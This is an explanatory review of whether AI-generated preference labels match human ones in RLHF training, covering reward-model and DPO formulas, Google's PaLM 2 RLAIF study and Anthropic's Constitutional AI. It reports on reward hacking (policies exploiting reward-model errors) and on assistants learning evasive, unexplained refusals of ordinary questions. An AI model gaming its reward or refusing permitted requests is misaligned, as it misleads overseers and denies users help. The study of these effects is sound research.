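# Does AI feedback match human feedback? The evidence on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness

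## How feedback from people and feedback from AI are used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the responses they picked. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same training, but another language model chooses between the responses. Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, which gives developers a reason to use AI feedback instead. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) reported that human raters liked the two kinds of model about equally on summarisation and helpful dialogue, and more often judged the AI-trained one harmless. How widely this result applies depends on how the preference labels are turned into a finished model.

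### From a pair of responses to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune it on example responses, which produces a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two limits of this imitation. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as the wrong choice among synonyms, and it teaches the model to copy poor examples along with good ones. Comparisons between responses carry information about quality that examples lack, and they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

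In the standard pipeline, the SFT model writes two responses to a prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. Developers use a dataset of these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores any response. A copy of the SFT model, called the policy, then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise its scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents this sequence as standard and treats RLAIF as a variation on it.

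The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to picks. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out as follows:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of a response, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded picks most probable, and it does so by minimising the loss

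$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \sigma(\Delta_\phi)\big], \qquad \Delta_\phi = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

where $\Delta_\phi$ is the gap between the two scores, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $y_w$ is the response the labeller picked, $y_l$ the one the labeller passed over, $\phi$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward model, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset.

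If the reward model scores the response the labeller picked at 1.2 and the other at 0.4, the gap is 0.8. The implied probability of the labeller's choice is $\sigma(0.8)$, or about 0.69, and the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37. Had the labeller picked the other response, the gap would be −0.8, the implied probability about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17. Training widens the gap slightly in the first case but makes a larger adjustment towards reversing it in the second. The reward model learns about quality only through these corrections, so it also learns a labeller's consistent quirks.

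The policy is then trained on a second objective:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the SFT model it started from. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second penalises the policy for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The drift is measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average over those responses of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)]$, a measure of how much likelier each response has become since the start. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of drift. Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta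 = 0.05$, and their final 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended 18 units from its start, an average penalty of 0.9 points of reward. At 18 units, a typical summary had become tens of millions of times likelier than before, but the change per token was far smaller because a summary contains several dozen tokens.

Without the penalty, the policy can start producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer indicate good responses. Researchers call exploiting such errors reward hacking. Lee and colleagues may have seen a mild case. Their policies, whether trained on human or AI feedback, often ended summaries with stray full stops and spaces, which the researchers removed before showing the summaries to raters.

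Training methods vary more between laboratories than the formulas suggest. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave the penalty for drifting from the initial model a weight of 0.001, and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Both they and Stiennon's team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), while Lee's team used a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE. When an RLHF result from one paper differs from an RLAIF result from another, the difference may therefore come from how the models were trained as well as from who or what labelled the data.

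Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the policy which best satisfies the second objective has a known mathematical form, and that one can solve that form backwards for the reward. The reward turns out to equal $\beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

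$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

and ordinary gradient descent on the policy does the rest, with no reinforcement learning loop. DPO needs labelled pairs just as the longer pipeline does, and nothing in the formula depends on who labelled them.

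### Replacing the annotator

RLAIF replaces human preference labels with labels from a language model. The name comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used AI labels for harmlessness but kept human labels for helpfulness. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists people and language models as two sources for the preference collection stage, with reward modelling and policy training following in either case.

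Lee and colleagues obtained their labels from an off-the-shelf model that had not been tuned for the task. The prompt gave instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and two candidate responses. It ended with a phrase such as "Preferred Summary=", so the next token should be "1" or "2". The researchers read off the probability the model assigned to each and rescaled the two to sum to one (the softmax of their log-probabilities). For example, if the model assigned 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "2" and the rest to other tokens, the rescaled values would be 0.75 and 0.25. Because the order of the responses affects a language model's preference, the researchers ran every pair again with the responses swapped and averaged the results. If the response that scored 0.75 in the first run scored 0.65 in the second, its final label would be 0.70. In some versions of the prompt, the model first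 explained which response was better, and the researchers appended that explanation before reading off the probabilities.

The result is a soft label, which records a degree of preference, whereas the human datasets record only which response was preferred. The reward model's loss becomes a weighted sum. For the pair above, with its score gap of 0.8, the loss is 0.70 × 0.37 + 0.30 × 1.17, or about 0.61. With a soft label of 0.70, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.85 and rises beyond it, whereas with a single pick it keeps falling as the gap widens. This version of RLAIF therefore replaces the human labeller with an AI and also passes the AI's uncertainty on to the reward model. To check the labels, Lee's team rounded each one to a pick and counted how often it matched the human annotator's, a share known as labeller alignment.

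### Where the human labels come from

Most of the human feedback in this comparison comes from two public datasets. One is the TL;DR preference data, which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI built in 2020. They started with about three million Reddit posts that Völske and colleagues had collected in 2017. Each post included the poster's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". After filtering for quality and for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, they had 123,169 posts. The summaries paired for comparison came from a changing mix of SFT models, trained policies and the original posters. OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons. Lee and colleagues count 92,000 in the version they used, which may include comparisons that OpenAI released as evaluation data.

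Stiennon and colleagues recruited annotators through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling firms, Scale and Lionbridge. These contractors had to pass a paid training stage in which the researchers checked their speed and agreement. Before reading a post, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading it. They then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The main criterion in their written instructions was whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy, with less weight on purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave annotators feedback throughout and dismissed the weakest performers.

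Anthropic's HH dataset (for "helpful and harmless") dates from April 2022. Bai and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, and on Upwork. The workers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and at each turn chose between two replies. For the helpful data, they asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the *more harmful* reply, so the "preferred" response is the one the worker did not choose. Bai and colleagues mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers discarded comparisons in which the worker indicated the weakest preference and treated the rest equally.

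Lee's team used the core of the HH dataset, which contains 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds with better models added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 harmlessness comparisons.

### Measuring the result

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one policy's response to another's. A win rate of 50% means that they like the two equally. The win rate depends on what the policy is compared with, so a policy can beat a weak SFT model 70% of the time and still be ordinary. Stiennon and colleagues reported win rates mainly against the posters' own summaries, and Lee and colleagues mainly against an SFT model.

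Response length also makes the win rate harder to interpret. Trained policies tend to write longer responses, and raters often favour these. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted the preferred summary from the policies' identities and the logarithm of the length ratio, then set the length term to zero. This gives a length-corrected win rate, which estimates how often a policy would win if both summaries were the same length. On their data, the correction lowered their policies' win rates against the posters' summaries by about five percentage points. Its accuracy depends on how well the regression models the effect of length on raters' choices.

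For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues found that many pairs of responses were equally safe, which makes a forced choice between them arbitrary. They had raters judge each response alone and reported the harmless rate, the share judged harmless. This rate does not measure usefulness. Bai and colleagues note in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but completely useless.

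Anthropic's papers report Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess that places many models on one scale. If model A has score $E_A$ and model B has $E_B$, the expected win rate of A over B is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

Equal Elo scores give a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. One point of reward equals about 174 Elo points, so the gap of 0.8 in the example above is a lead of about 139 Elo points, which gives a win rate of 69%. As with rewards, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so an Elo score of 150 in one paper may not represent the same quality as 150 in another.

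### What a fair comparison requires

Bai and colleagues tested whether fresh labels collected on improved models help. Their updated policy beat the older one, but it had also been trained on about 20% more data with better settings. So they trained two new policies with identical settings on datasets of equal size, about 44,000 comparisons each, and crowdworkers still preferred the policy trained on the fresher mixture. A test of human against AI labels also needs to keep dataset size and training settings the same.

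A comparison of human and AI feedback should use the same prompts and response pairs for both, so that only the labels differ. Lee's team did this by having the AI labeller judge the same pairs that people had judged. Other companies' models had written those pairs, so neither reward model trained on text from the policy it would later score, but this handicap applied to both. With the pairs fixed, the experiment tests whether an AI label is as useful as a human one. It does not test how the two compare on the same budget, although Lee's team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much.

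Both policies should also start from the same SFT model, and both reward models should get the same training. Stiennon and colleagues found that the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer both affected the quality of a reward model, so they trained between three and ten versions and kept the best. If a team trained ten versions with one kind of label and only one with the other, the number of attempts could explain the difference in results. For summarisation, Lee's team started the AI-feedback reward model from the SFT model and the human-feedback one from the plain pretrained model. They gave each the start that scored better on held-out human preferences, and the choice changed accuracy by about one percentage point. This can be defended as equal effort in place of equal settings, but it also means that human labels helped to tune the AI side. They did so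 again when the researchers chose their labelling prompts by agreement with human annotators. A team with no human labels could not have done either.

The evaluator has to be independent of both the human and AI labellers. Training pushes a policy towards whatever its labeller prefers, so if the AI labeller also judges the finished policies, the RLAIF policy has an unfair advantage. Using human raters removes this problem, though an AI can still influence which version of each policy they see. Lee's team had an off-the-shelf language model estimate win rates against the SFT model for versions from different points in training, then combined those estimates with their own reading of a dozen examples to make the selection. Human raters can also favour the policy trained on human labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers supplied the human labels for training and also judged the finished models, and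 a policy trained on one group's preferences should be expected to do well when the same group evaluates it.

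## The Google study that reported equal results

Researchers who write that AI feedback matches human feedback usually rely on one set of experiments, which Lee and colleagues ran at Google. Lee's team published its first results in September 2023 and presented the final paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024. For each of three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue), the team trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels. People judged both policies alongside the SFT model they had started from.

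### Training the two policies

All the models came from PaLM 2, a family of language models that Google released in 2023. The AI labeller was a version of PaLM 2 L (large) that Google had tuned to follow instructions but not trained with reinforcement learning. The policies and reward models were PaLM 2 XS (extra small). For summarisation, the researchers made the SFT model by fine-tuning PaLM 2 XS on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. For dialogue, they used the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 XS as the SFT model, without further fine-tuning.

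For each task, Lee's team tried several labelling prompts on a sample of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs and kept the one with the highest labeller alignment. The summarisation prompt defined four criteria (coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality), much as instructions for human annotators would, and included a request for an explanation before the choice. The prompt for helpful dialogue was a brief instruction with a request for an explanation. The harmlessness prompt used the same question that Anthropic's crowdworkers had answered, which response was *more harmful*. It included two worked examples, about embezzlement and ransomware, and no request for an explanation.

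PaLM 2 L then labelled each training pair twice, once in each order. In 18% of the summarisation pairs that the researchers checked, the model favoured the same position both times, nearly always the first, regardless of which summary was there. Averaging the two runs largely cancels this bias. For example, if the model gives 0.8 to whichever summary comes first, each summary scores 0.8 once and 0.2 once, so the final label is 0.5. The reward model then learns that the two summaries are about equally good, whereas a single run would have taught it that one was clearly better.

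The researchers trained one reward model on these soft labels and another on the original human picks. They trained each for two or three passes through the data, until accuracy stopped improving.

For the last stage they used a modified form of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. The policy writes a complete response, the reward model scores it, and each token in the response becomes more or less likely according to whether the score was higher or lower than expected. The loss for one response is

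$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PG}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big(R - V_\psi(s_t)\big)$$

where $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before that token, and $R$ is the reward model's score for the finished response. $V_\psi(s_t)$ is a prediction of that score by another network, the value model, which learns alongside the policy. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 and the finished summary scores 0.8. The factor in brackets is then 0.3, and lowering the loss makes the token more likely. Had the summary scored 0.2, the factor would be −0.3 and the token would become less likely. PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI and Anthropic used, adds limits on how far a single update can move the policy. Lee and colleagues thought that REINFORCE was simpler and good enough.

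They also kept a penalty for diverging from the SFT model, with a weight of 0.05 against 0.95 for the reward. The policies trained on human labels and those trained on AI labels had the same penalty, learning rate, number of passes and training prompts.

### What the raters preferred

For summarisation and helpful dialogue, raters saw a post or conversation with responses from several policies and ranked the responses from best to worst, with no ties allowed. The researchers turned the rankings into win rates for each pair of policies.

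| Comparison | Summarisation | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |

The small differences between the RLAIF and RLHF win rates over SFT were not statistically significant, and neither head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the SFT model. The extra length explains part of their lead over SFT, but it affected both about equally. Raters preferred RLAIF summaries to those written by the Reddit posters 79% of the time, and RLHF summaries 80% of the time.

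The head-to-head row is the most direct evidence of parity, because two policies can beat a weaker model equally often and still differ from each other. But the ban on ties pulls this number towards 50%. If raters cannot tell the two summaries apart in half of all cases and split those evenly, a policy that wins 60% of the remaining cases will have an overall win rate of only 55%. This is a realistic worry, since Lee's team read the summaries and found that the two policies often produced similar ones. Similar output is itself a kind of parity for someone who only wants a usable summariser, but it makes the test less sensitive to differences between the labels.

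When the summaries differed, the researchers noticed a different weakness in each policy. The RLHF policy seemed more prone to adding plausible details that were not in the post, such as saying the writer was 20 when the post gave no age. The RLAIF policy sometimes wrote less coherent or grammatical text, including run-on sentences. The researchers based these impressions on reading examples and did not count the errors, and one of the paper's own examples complicates the pattern. A teenager had bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for about 2,000 kr, and his mother wanted him to return the computer. The RLHF summary gave both prices correctly. The RLAIF summary gave the computer's price as 7,000 kr, though it also mentioned that some of the money came from a shared family card, which the RLHF summary left out. An overall ranking combines such strengths and errors, so two policies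 can score 50% against each other and still fail in different ways.

On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the SFT model. The difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant, and it is the only clear difference between the two kinds of feedback in the main results. However, a bare refusal and a useful, safe answer both count as harmless.

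Lee and colleagues also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but dropped it because neither human nor AI feedback produced a meaningful improvement over the SFT model after they corrected for length.

### How well the two sides match

The experiment rules out several explanations other than the labels for any difference between the two policies. Their reward models learned from the same pairs of responses. The policies were the same size, started from the same SFT model and were trained with the same algorithm on the same prompts. People judged their outputs for posts and conversations that the researchers had kept out of training.

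The match was incomplete because the two summarisation reward models had different starting points. The researchers had tried both starting points with both kinds of label and measured how often each reward model agreed with held-out human preferences.

| Starting point | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PaLM 2 XS | 79.3% | 73.0% |
| SFT model | 78.7% | 74.2% |

Each reward model started from whichever model gave it the higher accuracy. Using the same starting model for both would have lowered the human-feedback reward model's accuracy by 0.6 points or the AI-feedback one's by 1.2 points, which is small compared with the gap of about five points between them. Lee's team did not report how the choice affected the finished policies. Accuracy is an imperfect guide to that, since one of their more accurate reward models produced a worse policy than a less accurate one. The dialogue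 results are more reassuring, because both reward models started from the same instruction-tuned model and the two methods still came out about even on helpfulness.

The labels also differed in form, since only the AI labels used in training showed how strongly one response was preferred. The researchers used the confidence ratings that OpenAI's annotators had recorded to select clear cases when testing summarisation prompts, but not to grade the human labels for training. Graded labels might have improved the human-feedback reward model, or they might have made no difference.

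Lee's team removed stray full stops and spaces from the RLHF and RLAIF summaries, but not from the SFT model's. They wanted raters to judge content without being distracted by formatting, which is reasonable when comparing summaries, but the 71% and 73% therefore describe edited text. Raters might have liked the raw output less, in which case the SFT model would have won more often. The edit is neutral between the two trained policies only if both had the problem to a similar extent, and the team did not report how often each one added such symbols. An AI judge also helped to choose which version of each policy the raters saw.

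None of these departures clearly favours AI labels enough to create a false tie, but they make it hard to attribute a difference of one or two percentage points to the labels.

### Combining human and AI labels

If AI labels are about as good as human ones, adding them to a human dataset might help. Lee and colleagues tested this on summarisation. They used the RLHF policy and the SFT model to write new summaries of Reddit posts, and PaLM 2 L to label the pairs. They then trained a new reward model on the entire human dataset plus an equal amount of this AI-labelled data, and used that model to train a new policy.

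Adding AI feedback to human feedback brought no improvement. The policy trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human feedback alone in the same experiment (61% and 67% after correction for length). The combined policy won 48% of direct comparisons with the human-feedback policy. The researchers treated the two as equally good because the differences in the uncorrected win rates were not significant.

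This result has several possible explanations. PaLM 2 L's labels may mostly have duplicated the information in the human labels, or the two sets may have disagreed in ways that cancelled out. There may also have been enough labels already, so that adding more, even from humans, might have helped little. In the first version of the paper, the researchers reported that a reward model trained on 5,000 AI-labelled pairs was nearly as accurate as one trained on the full set, which was about twenty times larger. The experiment had no control to test this explanation, such as a policy trained on human labels for the same new pairs.

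Lee's team suggested two other ways to combine the sources. Developers could train first on AI feedback and then collect human preferences on the improved policy's output, or they could use far more AI labels than human ones. The main practical advantage of AI labels is their low cost, which an equal mixture does not exploit.

### What the labels cost

The researchers estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. Both figures come from 2023 price lists. For the AI label, they assumed a prompt of 830 tokens and an explanation of 61 tokens, with each pair going through the model twice. OpenAI then charged $0.03 per thousand tokens of input to GPT-4 and $0.06 per thousand tokens of output, so the cost was

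$$2 \times \left(830 \times \frac{\$0.03}{1000} + 61 \times \frac{\$0.06}{1000}\right) \approx \$0.057$$

They estimated the cost of a human label from the fee for Google Cloud's annotation service, about $0.11 per 50 words, and the average length of a post with two summaries, 304 words. At these rates, labelling 92,000 pairs would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with people.

The $0.06 estimate uses the price of GPT-4, but PaLM 2 L supplied the labels that produced the 71% win rate. Lee and colleagues also acknowledged that they had left out the cost of training annotators, having several people label the same pair, and setting up the AI labelling. To choose prompts as they did, a team would also need a few thousand human labels for each task. At $0.67 each, 3,000 to 4,000 labels would cost between $2,000 and $2,700, and more if the team kept only confident judgements, as the researchers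 did for summarisation. The saving would still be large on a dataset of this size, but on a dataset of 5,000 pairs, the cost of choosing the prompt would use up most of the saving.

### How the claim changed

The first version of the paper covered only summarisation. The researchers concluded that AI feedback could produce "comparable improvements" to human feedback, but left open whether the result held for other tasks, whether AI labels were cheaper than human ones, and whether combining the two would work better. They also asked whether a labeller no larger than the policy would be good enough, and whether a language model could score responses directly, without a separate reward model.

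A revised version took up all of these questions and added the two dialogue tasks. Lee and colleagues wrote in its abstract that RLAIF achieved "comparable or superior performance to RLHF". Only the harmlessness result supported "superior", since the other two tasks showed no significant difference. They also wrote that RLAIF could reach "human-level performance". The experiments compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean writing as well as a person does.

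In the abstract of the ICML version, Lee and colleagues claimed only "comparable performance" across the three tasks and replaced "human-level" with wording about being on a par with human feedback. They also changed the start of the title from "RLAIF" to "RLAIF vs. RLHF". In their conference slides, they likewise described RLAIF as "on par" with RLHF on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. That is a fair description of the ratings for summarisation and helpfulness, but it understates the measured gap of 12 points for harmlessness.

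*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the stronger wording from before the revision, describing RLAIF as "comparable to or even superior to RLHF" according to human raters, without naming the task on which it performed better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, more cautiously states that results suggest RLAIF can match RLHF on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue.

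### Replacing labels and replacing a feedback programme

In their slides, Lee and colleagues asked "Can RLAIF replace RLHF?", but their experiment answers a narrower question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers one response to another, given the prompt, with the probability that an AI does. In the Google study, the prompts and responses stayed the same, and PaLM 2 L supplied a new preference for each existing pair of responses.

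The policy trained on AI labels therefore still benefited from much human work. Reddit users had written the posts, and OpenAI's researchers had filtered them. Anthropic's crowdworkers had thought of the requests, held the conversations and provoked the harmful replies that made the harmlessness data informative. An AI labeller that only chooses between two responses does none of this. If nobody has thought to ask about a particular kind of fraud, the labeller will have no responses about it to compare.

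When human feedback is collected continuously, people can also label the model's latest responses, notice new kinds of failure and revise the instructions to annotators. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found that fresh comparisons collected on improved models produced a better policy than the same number of older ones. The human labels in the Google study lacked this advantage because they came from finished datasets. The tie is therefore weaker evidence that AI feedback would match annotators who work with the current policy every week.

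The fixed dataset also limited AI feedback. A developer could have an AI labeller compare new responses throughout training, at a few cents a pair, to keep the reward model up to date with the policy. Lee's team came closest to this when they had a language model score each new summary directly during training, but they did not compare it with a parallel programme of human feedback.

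## Why AI feedback came out ahead on harmlessness

In the Google study, AI feedback clearly beat human feedback only on harmless dialogue, with a harmless rate of 88% against 76%. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already reported a lead for AI feedback in *Constitutional AI*, published in December 2022. People judged the finished models in both studies. The lead still needs careful interpretation, because the people who label the training data and the people who judge the finished model can mean different things by "harmless".

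### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues wanted a model that would still decline unethical requests but would explain its objections. Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had learned from human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could be evasive for the rest of the conversation, giving stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" without explanation.

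Constitutional AI replaces human harmlessness labels with a short list of written principles, called the "constitution". Training has two stages, each with its own set of 16 principles.

The first stage started with a model trained by RLHF for helpfulness alone, which would answer harmful requests. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it named an app to use. The researchers prompted the model to write a critique identifying what was harmful or illegal in its answer, and then to rewrite the answer. The new version advised against hacking. They ran this cycle four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

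They did this for 182,831 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. The researchers then fine-tuned a plain pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful. This produced the SFT model for the next stage.

The second stage is RLAIF. The SFT model generates two responses to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained language model chooses between them, labelled A and B, using one of the principles. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities of "A" and "B" become a soft label, much as in the Google study. In a variant, the labeller reasoned step by step before choosing. This pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100% for nearly every choice, and policies trained on such labels gave more extreme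 responses. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, so 98% became 60%.

The reward model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so human labels made up more than two-fifths of its data. Human labels had also been used to train the helpful model that wrote the critiques and revisions.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

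To compare the trained models, crowdworkers held open-ended conversations in which two models replied at every turn, and they chose the better reply. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 snapshots (versions of the models, including some saved at different points in training). Each snapshot appeared in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores.

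The policies trained on AI harmlessness labels scored clearly higher for harmlessness than the policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and Bai and colleagues found that they were almost never evasive. The variant with step-by-step reasoning seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one without it.

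### What else differed between the models

Bai and colleagues disclose several differences besides the source of the labels. The first is what the human labels rewarded. When Anthropic collected its harmlessness data, it asked workers only about harm. A curt refusal does no harm, so a worker following the instructions would treat it as the safer reply. The researchers think these labels probably taught their reward model to favour evasive replies.

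The way the conversations developed may have made this worse. Workers chose the more harmful reply at each turn, so the conversations deteriorated. Bai and colleagues had already warned in their April 2022 paper that this method, though useful for exploring bad behaviour, was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

Anthropic changed the instructions for the new comparison, telling evaluators to prefer a response that explained its objection over an evasive one when the two were similarly harmless. The human-feedback policy was therefore trained under the old instructions but evaluated under the new ones, which the researchers had in mind when they designed the AI-feedback policy.

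The workers who judged the new models also came from a different firm, Surge AI, so the human-feedback policy may have lost the advantage of being judged by the group whose preferences it was trained on.

Finally, reinforcement learning from human feedback began with a plain pretrained model, while the AI-feedback policies began with the SFT model, which had already learned from revised answers that were rarely evasive. Bai and colleagues did not train a policy from that SFT model on human harmlessness labels, so some of the lead may come from the critique-and-revision stage. The AI labeller also judged text written by the SFT model, whereas people had judged text from Anthropic's older models, so the AI-feedback reward model was better matched to its policy's writing. The researchers kept the reinforcement learning settings and training prompts the same, but the two training methods still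 differed in more than their labels.

One result suggests that the new instructions mattered a great deal. The human-feedback policy's harmlessness score fell in the later stages of training. The researchers suspected that the policy was growing more evasive and that evaluators were marking it down for this. They also scored it with a language model trained to predict, on a scale from 0 to 4, how successful a red-teaming worker would feel at provoking harm. On that scale, the policy became steadily less harmful as training went on. The researchers caution that the scale may be poorly calibrated, since workers differ in how they use it. Even so, one would expect the two measures to diverge in this way if only the evaluators penalised evasion.

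### How new instructions can create a lead

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that one policy always explains its objections and gives a harmless response with probability $a$. Another always evades when it is being harmless, which happens with probability $b$. Assume that their failures are independent. If evaluators look only at harm and split ties evenly, the first policy's win rate is

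$$W_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a-b}{2}$$

If they prefer the explanation whenever both responses are harmless, it becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = a + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{2}$$

Under the new rule, the explaining policy wins whenever it is harmless, plus half of the cases in which both policies fail. If both are harmless 90% of the time, its win rate rises from 50% to 90.5%, a lead of about 390 Elo points, although neither policy has become safer. The new rule can even favour the less safe policy. If the evasive policy is harmless 99% of the time and the explaining policy 90%, the explaining policy wins 45.5% of comparisons under the old rule and about 90% under the new one, despite giving ten times as many harmful responses.

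Real policies are not always evasive. If the evasive policy in the first example were evasive in only half of its harmless responses, and evaluators split the other ties evenly, the explaining policy would still win about 70% of comparisons, a lead of roughly 150 Elo points, even though the two policies were equally safe.

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic trained three 175-billion-parameter policies from the same starting model and on the same prompts. None of them learned from human harmlessness labels. One learned from human helpfulness labels and Constitutional AI-style harmlessness labels from an AI. For the other two, the AI labeller followed principles about what is best for humanity. One of these "good for humanity" policies also learned from human helpfulness comparisons, and the other learned from AI feedback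 alone.

Crowdworkers, who were told to penalise evasion, rated the Constitutional AI policy slightly more harmless than the good-for-humanity policy trained with helpfulness data. The good-for-humanity policy trained on AI feedback alone fell behind late in training. But on a predicted harmfulness scale from 0 to 4, both good-for-humanity policies were less harmful than the Constitutional AI policy, and the one trained on AI feedback alone appeared the least harmful. Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how the two measures treat evasion. All three policies used AI labels to discourage harm, so the reversal cannot come from a difference between human and AI labellers.

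The experiment also shows that AI feedback can produce evasiveness. The policy trained on AI feedback alone became steadily less helpful, and after about 250 training steps it began to evade questions. When a user asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it replied that it was not designed to advise on such questions and recommended human experts. The version also trained on human helpfulness data answered directly that it would not use deception or harm to protect itself. Human helpfulness labels probably also did much to keep the original Constitutional AI policies from evading questions. When overtrained, however, those policies could become harsh or add stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

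### Rewriting the rules without relabelling

A defender of AI feedback can reply that being able to change the instructions is one of its advantages. Anthropic no longer wanted evasive answers, but its human labels still reflected the old aim. With AI feedback, developers can rewrite a few sentences and have the AI labeller judge every pair again. When their policy's answers sounded too accusatory, Bai and colleagues reworded the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

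This is a practical advantage, because developers often learn what they want only after seeing what a model does. But it is weak evidence that the AI labeller judged harm better than people did. The evaluators in Anthropic's test were people who had been asked to apply the new rule. Human annotators could have labelled training pairs under the same rule, and a policy trained on those labels would have been a fairer comparison.

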